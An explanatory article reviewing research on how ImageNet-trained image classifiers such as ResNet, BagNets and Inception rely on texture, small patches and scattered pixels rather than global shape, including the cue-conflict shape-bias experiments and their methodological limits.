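# How pretrained image networks such as ResNet and EfficientNet rely on cues people do not expect

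## ResNet, EfficientNet and what it means to rely on an image cue

ResNet and EfficientNet are two families of convolutional neural networks, programs that name the object in a photograph. Researchers at Microsoft published ResNet in 2015, and researchers at Google published EfficientNet in 2019. Both groups trained their networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and anyone can download trained versions. Many people use these versions to build other systems, such as car detectors or classifiers of medical scans, rather than to predict ImageNet labels, because the networks already turn pictures into informative numbers.

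Experiments over the past decade have indicated that these networks base many of their answers on surface texture, small fragments, particular spatial frequencies, faint pixel patterns, colour or background, where a person would use the object's shape. Researchers still disagree about which of these cues the networks rely on and how strongly, partly because they use the word "rely" to mean different things.

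### ImageNet and convolution

The full ImageNet holds more than 14 million images, but in most papers the name means a 1,000-class subset used for an annual competition. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced ResNet in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. They trained it on the subset's 1.28 million training images and evaluated it on 50,000 separate validation images. Each image has one label. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the network's highest-scoring class matches the label, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the label is among the five highest-scoring classes. Some classes are very narrow, including 90 breeds of dog. Some terrier breeds have much the same outline, so a network probably needs more than shape to score well.

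Each layer of a convolutional network has a set of filters, which are small grids of numbers, often 3×3. The network slides each filter over the image, multiplies the filter's numbers by the pixel values underneath, and adds up the products at each position. These sums form a map of where the filter's pattern occurs. The next layer applies its own filters to these maps. Because the network uses the same filter everywhere, it can learn a pattern in one part of an image and detect it in any other. Training adjusts the filters' numbers until the network's final answers match the labels, so nobody has to specify the patterns.

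The receptive field of a unit is the region of the original image that can affect its output. For a 3×3 filter in the first layer, that region is 3×3 pixels. A second 3×3 filter on top combines a 3×3 block of those outputs, so its receptive field is 5×5. ResNet also halves the width and height of the grid five times, from 224×224 to 7×7. After each halving, neighbouring positions correspond to places twice as far apart in the image, so each further 3×3 filter widens the receptive field by twice as much as before. In the original 50-layer ResNet, the receptive field at the last grid is 483 pixels wide, more than double the width of the image. The architecture therefore allows the network to use the whole outline of an object, but doesn't guarantee that training will lead it to do so.

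The last step is pooling. Each of the 49 positions in the 7×7 grid carries a list of numbers (2,048 of them in the 50-layer ResNet). The network averages each number over the 49 positions and computes a score for every class as a weighted sum of the averages. With x_p for the list at position p, and w and b for the weights and the constant of one class, the score is

score = w · (average of x_p) + b = average of (w · x_p) + b

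The right-hand side computes the same quantity in a different order. Each position produces its own score for the class, and the network averages the scores, so shuffling the 49 positions would not change the average at this stage. A pattern that recurs over much of the image, such as fur along a flank, therefore enters the average many more times than a pattern that occurs once.

### Skip connections and joint scaling

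By 2015 researchers knew that deeper networks tended to do better, up to a point. He and colleagues trained an 18-layer and a 34-layer network of the plain kind, and the deeper one had the higher error, 28.54% against 27.94% on the validation images. It also had the higher error on the training images, which rules out overfitting as the explanation. This is odd, because the deeper network could in principle copy the shallower one and let its extra layers pass their input through unchanged. Training did not find that solution. The remedy was the skip connection, which adds the input x of a small block of layers back to the block's output, so that the block yields F(x) + x. The layers now have to learn only the difference from their input, and if the best thing to do is nothing, training can push F towards zero. With skip connections the error of the 34-layer network fell to 25.03%, and networks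 of 152 layers became trainable. An ensemble of these won the 2015 ImageNet competition with a top-5 error of 3.57%. (He and colleagues write "shortcut connections"; the term has nothing to do with shortcut learning.)

EfficientNet came from asking how to enlarge a network when more computing power is available. A network can have more layers (depth), more filters per layer (width) or larger input images (resolution). Tan and Le (2019), in *EfficientNet*, observed that enlarging any one of these brings diminishing returns, and they scaled all three together. They reasoned that the same object covers more pixels in a larger image, so the network needs more layers to span it and more filters to register the finer detail. A single number φ sets the size, with depth growing as 1.2^φ, width as 1.1^φ and resolution as 1.15^φ. Doubling the depth doubles the computation, but doubling the width or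 the resolution quadruples it, so Tan and Le looked for constants with depth × width² × resolution² close to 2, which means each step of φ roughly doubles the computation. They found the smallest network, B0, by automated search and scaled it up to produce B1 to B7. B0 reaches 77.1% top-1 accuracy with 5.3 million weights, against 76.0% and 26 million for the 50-layer ResNet, and B7 reaches 84.3%.

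### One architecture, several sets of weights

An architecture specifies how the parts of a network are connected. The weights are the numbers set by training, and they are published as a file. PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks, lists two such files for the 50-layer ResNet (ResNet-50) on its *resnet50* documentation page. Both hold 25,557,032 weights and take up 97.8 MB, but one reaches 76.13% top-1 accuracy and the other 80.858%.

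The gap comes almost entirely from the training recipe, which includes the schedule, the loss and any changes made to the images during training. PyTorch's *How to Train State-Of-The-Art Models Using TorchVision’s Latest Primitives* (2021) describes each part of the recipe. The older recipe made 90 passes through the training images, with random crops and mirror images. The newer one makes 600 passes. It also distorts the images at random, blanks out rectangles, blends pairs of images (Mixup), pastes a piece of one image into another (CutMix), and softens the labels to make the network less overconfident. Longer training brought the largest gain, 1.8 points, although PyTorch warns that the older recipe would not have gained as much from extra time alone.

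In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) wrote accuracy as a function of the architecture, the training setting and noise. They collected training recipes for an unmodified ResNet-50 and added their own.

| Recipe for ResNet-50 | Passes through the data | Mixup and CutMix | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet recipe, as Wightman and colleagues list it | 90 | no | 75.3% |
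| PyTorch, older weights | 90 | no | 76.13% |
| Wightman and colleagues, short recipe | 100 | yes | 78.1% |
| Wightman and colleagues, long recipe | 600 | yes | 80.4% |
| PyTorch, newer weights | 600 | yes | 80.858% |

So "ResNet-50" in a paper from 2018 and "ResNet-50" in a product from 2024 may well be different networks. PyTorch now defaults to the newer weights, while the early experiments on image cues used older ones. Hugging Face's *Model card for resnet50.ra_in1k* describes another set, trained with a different recipe, and gives its type as "Image classification / feature backbone". A backbone is a pretrained network used as the first stage of another system, either frozen or trained further on the new task (fine-tuned).

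### Why cues other than shape came as a surprise

Accuracy figures like these do not show which properties of an image a network uses. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018) reported experiments that pointed to texture as a stronger influence than shape when the two conflict. Most researchers had long thought that networks recognise objects by shape. On this view, early layers detect edges, middle layers combine edges into parts such as wheels and windows, and late layers combine parts into a car. The paper named this the shape hypothesis and traced it through well-known reviews, including one from 2015 by Yann LeCun and co-authors, in which middle layers recognise "parts of familiar objects". There was evidence for this view. Visualisations of late layers often highlighted object parts. Convolutional networks were also the best available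 predictors of activity in the brain's object-recognition pathway, and people recognise objects by shape more than by any other property.

The same paper distinguishes cues from features. A cue is a property of the image that could indicate the class, such as an outline or a colour, while a feature is something the network has learned to compute. A network may well have features that respond to outlines even though its answers hardly depend on outlines.

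People expected networks to rely on shape because they tacitly assumed that human-like performance implies a human-like strategy, according to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). The paper illustrates this assumption with rats that seemed to learn a maze by telling apart subtle shades of colour, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. They were actually smelling the paint. The story rests on a personal communication, so it is more useful as an illustration than as evidence. Calling a cue "counterintuitive" describes the expectations of the people observing the network. Training rewards correct labels, so a rule based on fur is a good rule by that measure if it produces them.

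### Texture, global shape and local shape

A texture is a surface pattern whose statistics are the same across a region, such as fur, gravel or woven cloth, so crops from different places look alike. Geirhos and colleagues used this definition in 2018 and noted that it counts a picture filled with bottles as a texture, though not a single bottle. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, also require the pattern to stay recognisable in patches of different sizes, as honeycomb does. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, use a broader definition that includes fine surface detail and rapid local variation in general.

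Global shape is the overall outline of an object and the arrangement of its parts. Local shape is the contour of a part or fragment, such as an ear or the rim of a wheel. Kim and colleagues give the example of an iPod and a comic book, which share a rectangular outline but differ in local structure.

There is no sharp border between local shape and texture. A single fish scale has a contour, but a few hundred scales together make a texture. Blurring an image to remove texture also softens small contours, and cutting it into tiles to remove shape leaves some contours intact inside each tile. Much of the disagreement over texture bias comes from people drawing the border in different places.

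### Spurious cues and shortcuts

A spurious cue is one that goes with a class in the training images but isn't part of the object. Grass is a spurious cue for cows because most photographs of cows contain it, whereas fur is at least part of the cat. In the 2020 paper, Geirhos and colleagues describe a network for detecting pneumonia in X-rays that had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan. Some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others, so the network's predictions were fairly good until it was given scans from hospitals outside the training data.

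A shortcut is a rule rather than a cue. Geirhos and colleagues define it as a rule that works on the training images and on new images from the same source, which is what an ordinary test set contains, but fails when conditions change. In their toy example, a network learns to tell stars from moons in training pictures where stars always appear at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network could tell them apart by shape, by location, or by counting white pixels, because the moons are smaller. All three rules pass an ordinary test, but the location rule fails when the shapes are moved around.

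Shortcuts and spurious cues overlap, but a shortcut can also rely on a cue that is not spurious. Texture is not a spurious cue for cats, for example, but a rule that uses only texture is a shortcut if it fails on a statue of a cat. Calling a rule a shortcut also takes some judgement, because a shortcut departs from the intended solution and, as Geirhos and colleagues concede, what counts as intended depends on who is judging.

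### Sufficiency, preference and reliance

Suppose a network sorts photographs of ten kinds of animal, including zebras and leopards, and gets 96 out of 100 right. Only two cues, the coat and the outline, help identify the animal. The numbers are invented.

The network still gets 88 pictures right when a piece of hide fills each one and no outline remains. It gets 90 right when the animals are painted plain grey, so that only the outline remains. Each cue is close to *sufficient*, meaning that the network still classifies most pictures correctly from that cue alone.

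*Preference* means which cue decides the answer when two conflict. If the network is shown 100 leopard outlines filled with zebra stripes and labels 72 as zebra, 18 as leopard and 10 as something else, texture decides its answer four times as often as shape. The usual measure is shape bias, the number of correct shape answers divided by the number of correct shape and texture answers together. Here, it is 18 out of 90, or 20%.

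*Reliance* is how much accuracy the network loses when a cue is removed from otherwise ordinary pictures. Accuracy drops from 96 to 90 without the coat and from 96 to 88 without the outline. Relative accuracy (accuracy with the cue suppressed, divided by accuracy on the originals) is therefore 94% without the coat and 92% without the outline. The network relies only a little on either cue, because it can use one when the other is missing, and it relies slightly more on the outline. A report that this network has a strong texture bias and a report that it relies more on shape could both be true.

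A differently trained network might identify the animal only when its coat and outline agree. Neither cue would then be sufficient, and removing either would greatly reduce accuracy. The network would label most of the zebra-striped leopards as neither zebra nor leopard, so few of its answers would show a preference for coat or outline.

The last two measures, shape bias and reliance, have known weaknesses. Shape bias is a ratio, and Kim and colleagues point out that a network with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%, although the first barely responds to either cue. Burgert and colleagues add that a cue may win a conflict because it is more conspicuous in the picture, not because it is the better guide to the class. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026)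 argue that the fall in accuracy after a cue is removed reflects both the network's dependence on the cue and the amount of information about the class that the removal destroyed. Removal was perfect in the invented example, but with real photographs one experimenter blurs and another scrambles, and there is no obvious way to equate an amount of blur with an amount of scrambling.

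## Recognising objects from small patches and scattered pixels

Researchers have tested whether networks can recognise objects from fragments of a photograph. They have built networks that cannot combine distant parts of an image, and they have deleted pixels from images until an ordinary network had only just enough left to recognise the object. In both cases, the networks were highly accurate using very little of the image.

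### Networks restricted to small patches

Before deep learning, many image classifiers counted how often each of a set of small visual patterns occurred in a picture, without regard to where, much as a spam filter might count words without regard to their order. These bag-of-features models reached at best about 75% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built a deep network that also ignores where the patterns occur, and called it a BagNet.

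Brendel and Bethge built BagNets from ResNet-50 by replacing most of its 3×3 filters with 1×1 filters, which combine the numbers at one position and so don't widen the receptive field. The three versions have receptive fields 9, 17 and 33 pixels wide. Like ResNet-50, a BagNet produces class scores at each position and averages them, but each position's scores depend on one small patch, whereas in ResNet-50 they can depend on the whole image. Because a BagNet combines distant patches only by averaging their scores, it cannot detect whether they fit together. Brendel and Bethge point out that five unconnected wheels would give such a model more evidence for a bicycle than a normal photograph of one.

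Geirhos and colleagues published top-5 accuracies for all three versions beside the standard network:

| Network | Width of patch | Share of a 224×224 image | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 9 pixels | 0.2% | 70.0% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 pixels | 0.6% | 80.3% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 pixels | 2.2% | 86.4% |
| ResNet-50 | whole image | 100% | 92.9% |

Brendel and Bethge themselves report slightly higher top-5 accuracies of 80.5% for 17-pixel patches and 87.6% for 33-pixel patches. The 17-pixel version matches AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would give a top-5 accuracy of 0.5%.

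A BagNet adds up the scores of small patches, so anyone can trace its answer to particular patches. Brendel and Bethge searched the validation images for the patches with the highest scores for each class. For the tench, a large fish, these often showed fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold up their catch for the camera. For book jackets, they showed cover text, which led to confusion with T-shirts and websites. For flamingos they showed beaks, and for grooms the place where suit meets neck. One picture of a cleaver near sliced cucumber was misclassified as "Granny Smith" because of the green edges of the slices.

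Some of these patches show local shapes, such as a beak, rather than textures. Brendel and Bethge note that much of the evidence lay around the contours of objects and on the eyes and legs of animals, while the forest behind a deer contributed almost nothing. BagNets therefore provide little evidence about the role of texture versus shape in general, but they show that fairly high accuracy on ImageNet doesn't require global shape. Geirhos and colleagues found that BagNets do far worse on a version of ImageNet with its textures replaced.

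This result is about ImageNet. A standard ResNet-50 might reach its answers quite differently, because it isn't forced to ignore layout as Brendel and Bethge's networks were. Its extra 6.5 points of top-5 accuracy must come from information that a 33-pixel patch doesn't contain, or from combining patches in a more complex way.

### How closely ordinary networks resemble BagNets

Brendel and Bethge ran several comparisons to close this gap. The best known uses texturised images, which come from a method that Gatys, Ecker and Bethge introduced in 2015. For every pair of filters in a layer, the method multiplies the two responses at each position and sums the products over the image. The resulting table, called a Gram matrix, records which patterns occur together but not where. The method then generates a new image with nearly the same tables, so that the small patterns survive in a scrambled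 arrangement. (Cutting up the photograph and shuffling the pieces would be simpler, but receptive fields overlap the cuts.)

VGG-16, an older convolutional network without skip connections, classified 90.1% of the original images correctly and 79.4% of the texturised ones. People find the texturised versions much harder to recognise. The comparison somewhat favours the network, because the method preserves statistics of a network's own filters and isn't designed to preserve what people use. It can't be repeated on a ResNet, because this kind of texture synthesis fails with ResNet and DenseNet architectures, and Brendel and Bethge say that nobody fully understands why. According to Geirhos and colleagues, Gatys and his co-authors had already found that a simple linear classifier given only the Gram matrices was almost as accurate as the original network.

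A second comparison looks for interactions between parts of an image. If a network merely adds up evidence from separate patches, then masking several distant patches at once should lower the class score by the sum of the separate losses:

score(image) − score(all patches masked) = Σ_i [score(image) − score(patch i masked)]

A BagNet scores each small patch of an image separately and averages the scores. Masking several patches at once therefore changes its output by the sum of the changes from masking each one alone, as long as the patches lie further apart than the network's receptive field. Brendel and Bethge tested how closely ordinary networks follow this rule. They masked about a quarter of each image in a regular grid, replacing each patch with its average colour, and measured how well the change from masking all the patches together correlated with the sum of the individual changes.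 VGG-16 showed few interactions between parts more than 30 pixels apart, while deeper and more accurate networks showed more.

The most direct evidence about ResNet-50 came from masking the patches that mattered most to a BagNet. When Brendel and Bethge covered the 100 highest-scoring squares of 8×8 pixels, about 13% of the image, the average probability that ResNet-50 gave its leading class fell to 0.26. Covering squares chosen by the best of the standard attribution methods, which compute each pixel's importance from inside ResNet-50 itself, lowered the probability only to 0.38. So ResNet-50 depends heavily on the same places as a BagNet, but it may use them differently. A patch containing an eye could matter both to a network that adds up fragments and to one that uses the eye's position in the face. Brendel and Bethge claim only that many ImageNet networks follow a similar strategy "at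 least in part", and the evidence for that is stronger for VGG-16 than for the ResNets.

### Deleting pixels from ordinary images

BagNets still receive every pixel of the photograph, in small pieces. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, asked how few pixels an unmodified network needs. They defined a sufficient input subset as a minimal set S of pixels for which f_c(x_S) ≥ τ. Here x_S is the image with all pixels outside S masked, f_c is the probability the network gives to class c, and τ is a threshold the experimenter picks. They searched for these subsets using a method called backward selection.

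1. Mask each remaining pixel in turn and record the network's confidence in its original answer.
2. Permanently mask the pixel whose absence did the least harm, and repeat until none are left.
3. Restore the pixels in reverse order, starting with the last one removed, until the confidence reaches τ.

For an image of 299×299 pixels, this search takes about four billion runs of the network. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) introduced a faster version, Batched Gradient SIS. It computes the gradient of the confidence with respect to the mask, which estimates for all pixels at once how masking each one would change the confidence. It then masks the 100 pixels that seem least useful and recalculates, so a whole image takes about 900 rounds. The set it finds always meets the threshold, but may be larger than the one the slow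 search would find.

They ran the slow search on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32-pixel images in ten classes, with two small ResNets and a VGG16. At a threshold of 99%, the average subset held between 2.2% and 2.5% of the image, or roughly 25 pixels. For ImageNet they used the fast search and a threshold of 90%, mainly on Inception v3, a convolutional network from Google, with further tests on ResNet-50. Inception v3 needed an average of 9.1% of the pixels in the 23,080 validation images (of 50,000) that it classified with at least 90% confidence. Class averages ranged from 1.1% for bearskins to 40% for English foxhounds.

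The pixel subsets look like scattered dots. In a picture of a pizza, they lay on the table and the rim of the plate. They included bamboo in a picture of a giant panda, and were in the sky in one of a traffic light. Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a network finds strong evidence for a class in regions that contain nothing meaningful to a person. They showed four people 100 CIFAR-10 images with only 5% of the pixels visible. The people identified 19.2% correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and about 94% for whole images. With half the pixels, they identified 68.2%. The comparison is a little unfair to the people because backward selection had chosen pixels that were useful to a network. Nobody tested people on the ImageNet subsets.

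Across ImageNet, the selected pixels clustered along the image borders, which Carter and colleagues took as a sign that Inception v3 relies heavily on backgrounds. That inference is weak because the pixels' locations depend partly on the search method. On CIFAR-10, the fast search also favoured the edges, but the slow search gave different maps for the same kinds of network, and a cluster along the bottom edge for one ResNet came from how the search broke ties. Carter and colleagues reply, correctly, that every subset is sufficient whichever search finds it. But an image can contain many sufficient subsets, so finding one at the border doesn't show that the network would lose accuracy without the border.

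### The objection that masked images are unlike any photograph

None of the networks in these experiments was trained on photographs with 90% of their pixels missing. Their confidence on such images may be a meaningless result of the unfamiliar input, in which case the remaining pixels would reveal nothing about how the networks handle whole photographs.

Carter and colleagues first checked whether overconfidence explained the result. They rescaled the networks' probabilities to match actual accuracy and searched again for pixel subsets. The average subset for one CIFAR-10 ResNet grew from 2.5% to 3.5% of the image, still far too little for a person to recognise the object. For VGG16 it grew from 2.2% to 8.3%, but only 23 test images still passed the 99% confidence threshold, down from 9,048.

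Their main answer was to train new networks only on sparse images, so that such images would be normal inputs. They kept the top 5% of pixels in every CIFAR-10 image and the top 10% in every ImageNet image, and set the rest to zero. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen pixels.

| Network and images | Original network, whole images | Original network, selected pixels | New network, selected pixels | New network, random pixels |
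|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 (5% kept) | 95.2% | 94.8% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 (5% kept) | 93.7% | 93.3% | 92.6% | 53.7% |
| Inception v3, ImageNet (10% kept) | 77.2% | 73.9% | 71.4% | 64.5% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet (10% kept) | 76.1% | 45.1% | 65.7% | 55.7% |

Carter and colleagues conclude that the selected pixels hold real statistical patterns, which carry over from training images to test images with minimal loss of accuracy. The loss was minimal on CIFAR-10 but larger on ImageNet, where the original ResNet-50 lost 31 points of top-1 accuracy and its retrained counterpart lost 10.

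Retraining also creates a problem, because the positions of the selected pixels can reveal the class. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) give the example of a task in which the object is either on the left or on the right. If a method masks the object, a new network can use the position of the hole to get the answer. They trained a ResNet-18 on masks alone, with no pixel values, and it reached almost 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 85% with full images. Their masks came from attribution methods, not backward selection, so it is unknown how much the pixel positions revealed in Carter and colleagues' experiment.

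Some of Carter and colleagues' supplementary results suggest that the choice of pixels revealed a lot about the first network's answer. Their smaller network, ResNet20, reached 92.5% accuracy when they trained it on whole CIFAR-10 images, but 94.9% when they trained it on the 5% of pixels that the more accurate ResNet18 had selected. ResNet18 fell from 95.2% to 92.5% on pixels that ResNet20 had selected. It would be strange for a network to do better with a twentieth of the image unless the selection itself revealed the first network's answer. Backward selection makes this possible because, even in test images, it picks pixels that support the class the first network predicted.

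Random pixels can't leak the class in this way, so the control is more trustworthy. A new Inception v3 still reached 64.5% accuracy with a random tenth of the pixels, and its top-5 accuracy was higher than with the selected tenth (85.4% against 83.7%). But a random tenth of a 224×224 image is about 5,000 pixels, as many as in a 71×71 thumbnail, and they cover the whole scene. Coarse outlines and colours probably survive, so this accuracy need not come from patterns that would be meaningless to a person.

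*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) notes that retraining produces a different network, so findings about it may not hold for the original. The original ResNet-50 scored 0.28% when given a random tenth of the pixels in each ImageNet image, so the retrained network's ability to use those pixels came from the new training.

### Later tests on newer networks

The BagNet and overinterpretation results describe older networks. Brendel and Bethge used the older kind of training recipe, and the ResNet-50 that Carter and colleagues tested had an accuracy of 76.13%, the same as PyTorch's older weights. Later researchers have looked for minimal sufficient regions in newer networks, but they used other search methods.

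Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, divided each image into 49 squares instead of using scattered pixels. They replaced the missing squares with a blurred copy of the image and searched for the smallest sets that kept at least 90% of the network's original confidence. Each square is 32 pixels wide, close to the patch size of a BagNet-33. The blur makes the test images less unusual, but it also leaves some coarse outline and colour everywhere. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, used individual pixels on a blank background and required only that the network's top answer stay the same.

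| Network | Experiment | Average share of the image needed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, older recipe | Jiang, Khorram and Li | 15% |
| ResNet-50 variants, newer recipes | Jiang, Khorram and Li | 12–13% |
| ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional network | Jiang, Khorram and Li | 13% |
| Swin-T, a transformer | Jiang, Khorram and Li | 16% |
| ResNet-152, three versions | Kelly and colleagues | 13–14% |
| Inception V3 | Kelly and colleagues | 24% |
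| EVA Giant, a transformer with a billion weights | Kelly and colleagues | 5% |

If anything, ResNet-50 needs slightly less of the image when trained with newer recipes. Jiang, Khorram and Li also found more alternative sufficient sets per image, about 10 to 11 compared with 7 for the older recipe. A network with many alternatives can lose any one of them and still be right, so a small sufficient set doesn't imply a fragile answer.

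The percentages depend considerably on the method. Inception v3 needed 9% of the image in Carter and colleagues' experiment and 24% in Kelly and colleagues', even though Carter and colleagues' condition was stricter. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that a small set of pixels may partly reflect how well a network classifies masked images. They suggest that the largest networks' tiny sets may be a sign of overfitting, but those networks were among the most accurate in the comparison, and greater tolerance of missing pixels would produce the same figures.

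The two pixel experiments gave opposite results for misclassified images. Carter and colleagues found smaller pixel subsets for misclassified CIFAR-10 images than for correctly classified ones, and argued that reliance on sparse patterns was harming accuracy. On ImageNet, Kelly and colleagues found that misclassified images needed sets that were larger by 2.6% of the image. None of these experiments, early or late, included an EfficientNet.

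## Texture against shape in images where the two conflict

An ordinary photograph of a cat shows both its outline and its fur, so a correct answer doesn't reveal which one a network used. Geirhos and colleagues separated the two by making hybrid images with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Whether a network answers "cat" or "elephant" then shows whether it relied on shape or texture. This cue-conflict experiment is the main source of the claim that ImageNet networks are biased towards texture. Even Burgert and colleagues, who reject the claim, describe the experiment as the de facto standard for measuring such biases.

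### Why silhouettes and edge drawings were not enough

Geirhos and colleagues first tried a simpler approach, removing the texture to see whether the network still recognised the object. They collected 160 colour photographs of single objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as bear, bottle, chair and truck. They made greyscale versions, black silhouettes and edge drawings of these photographs. Networks and people recognised nearly all the colour and greyscale pictures. The networks did much worse than people on the silhouettes, and worse still on the edge drawings.

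A network that relies on texture would produce these results, but so would one that has never seen a line drawing. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) show how large it may be in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*. They showed 40 silhouettes to VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16. The correct class was among the network's top five answers for 20 of the silhouettes in black on white, but for only nine in red on white and seven in white on black, even though the outlines were the same and none of the versions had any texture. The network got two of 40 outline drawings right. Its first or second answer was "envelope" for 14 of them, probably because thin black lines on white look like writing on an envelope.

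### Building the hybrid images

The hybrids avoid blank surfaces, so they look more like the photographs the networks were trained on. For the textures, Geirhos and colleagues collected 48 pictures, three per category. For animals, they used close-ups of skin or fur that filled the frame. Most manufactured objects have no distinctive surface, so they used pictures of many copies side by side, such as rows of bottles. They replaced any object or texture picture that one of their four networks misclassified. Otherwise, a network might fail to choose a hybrid's texture only because it had never recognised that texture.

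They combined the pictures by style transfer, a method that Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, had used to repaint a photograph in the manner of famous paintings. It extends the texture synthesis that Brendel and Bethge used for their scrambled images. The texture is again represented by Gram matrices, with entries

G_ij = Σ_k F_ik F_jk

where F_ik is the response of filter i at position k. These matrices don't record where patterns occur, so the method also compares filter responses position by position to preserve the object's shape. In the original version it works as follows.

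1. Run the object photograph through VGG-19 and store the responses of one of the later layers.
2. Run the texture picture through the same network and store the Gram matrices of five layers.
3. Start from random noise and compute loss = α × (squared difference from the stored responses) + β × (squared difference from the stored Gram matrices).
4. Adjust the pixels slightly to lower the loss, and repeat.

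Gatys and colleagues point out that usually no image satisfies both requirements perfectly. Each hybrid is therefore a compromise, and the experimenter can influence whether the shape or the texture is more visible by changing the ratio of α to β.

Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 hybrids, five for each combination of 16 shapes and 16 textures. They analyzed 1,200 of them, leaving out the 80 whose shape and texture came from the same category.

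### The task for people and for networks

Ten people saw all the hybrids in a 47-minute session. In each trial, they saw a small square for 300 milliseconds, the image for 200, and a pattern of noise for another 200, then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. (The paper's main text gives 300 milliseconds for the image, but the stated trial length only adds up with 200.) The noise limits feedback processing in the visual system, which makes the comparison fairer to networks that process an image in a single forward pass. Participants were told to click on the category they saw and that there was no right or wrong answer.

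The networks choose among 1,000 classes, so the researchers had to convert their answers into the 16 categories introduced in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018). The method, described in the same paper, is to add up the probabilities of all the classes in each category, such as tabby and Siamese for "cat", and take the category with the highest sum. For one image of a cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50 gave 63.9% to Indian elephant, 26.4% to indri (a kind of lemur) and 9.6% to black swan, so its answer counts as "elephant".

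The method used to convert a network's probabilities for the 1,000 ImageNet classes into 16 broader categories can affect the result. Adding up the probabilities in each category favours categories that contain many classes, such as dog. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues took the average instead in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021). Only about a fifth of the classes belong to any of the 16 categories, so a network that gives a high probability to a class outside them, such as a lemur, still has to give one of the 16 answers.

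### How the shape-bias score works

The score counts only answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

Suppose a network classifies the 1,200 hybrids and gives 240 answers that match the shape, 560 that match the texture and 400 that match neither. Its shape bias is 240 ÷ 800, or 30%, and the 400 other answers drop out. Now suppose further training turns 200 of the texture answers into answers that match neither cue. The shape bias rises to 240 ÷ 600, or 40%, although the network doesn't recognise a single additional shape. (The numbers are invented.)

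Answers of this third kind were common in the real experiment. Geirhos and colleagues note that a substantial fraction of the hybrids seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise, and they plotted the share of usable answers beside the scores.

### People chose shape and networks chose texture

| Observer | Shape answers | Texture answers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
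| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The difference between people and networks is very large, and it isn't limited to these four networks. Geirhos and colleagues found similar texture biases in ResNet-152, in DenseNet-121 and in a ResNet-101 trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs. When Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues tested 52 networks in 2021, several kinds had a higher shape bias than standard convolutional networks, but none matched people. A ResNet-50 trained on images with replaced textures had a shape bias of 81%, so the ResNet architecture does not itself prevent a high shape bias. VGG-16, which has the lowest score in the table, is also the most similar to the network normally used for style transfer, but it is unclear whether the two facts are connected.

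Two control experiments tested whether people's answers depended on the instructions. Ten new participants who were told to ignore the textures answered almost the same way as people given neutral instructions. Another ten, told to ignore the shapes and click on the texture, still showed a substantial shape bias. People apparently can't switch to texture at will, at least at this speed. The controls don't rule out an effect of the response screen, which showed icons of objects. Burgert and colleagues suspect these icons biased unsure participants towards shape.

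*A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) notes another limit of the test, which is that it covers 16 highly familiar categories, whereas psychologists test children's shape bias with novel objects. It also reports that pretrained networks gave more shape-based responses than untrained ones. Training on photographs therefore seems to increase the influence of shape, even if texture remains stronger.

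### Texture confined to the object

Style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture. Baker and colleagues instead placed it only inside the object's silhouette and left the rest white. For example, they made a teapot with the surface of a golf ball and a camel with zebra stripes. They tested VGG-19 on 40 such images, with all 1,000 classes as possible answers.

| Result for VGG-19 | 20 manufactured objects | 20 animals |
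|---|---|---|
| Top answer matches the shape | 5 | 0 |
| Shape class more probable than texture class | 14 | 3 |
| Average probability of the shape class | 17.9% | 1.75% |
| Average probability of the texture class | 3.2% | 3.7% |

The network gave texture a higher probability than shape in 23 of the 40 images and shape a higher probability in 17, a much narrower margin than in the other experiment. Its top answer matched the shape five times and the texture four times. By Geirhos and colleagues' formula that would be a shape bias of 56%, but the figure rests on only nine images. The other 31 top answers matched neither cue, so the results show mostly misclassification rather than a strong preference for shape or texture. For example, the network classified an aeroplane covered in otter fur as a hatchet, with "nail" and "hook" as its next most probable answers.

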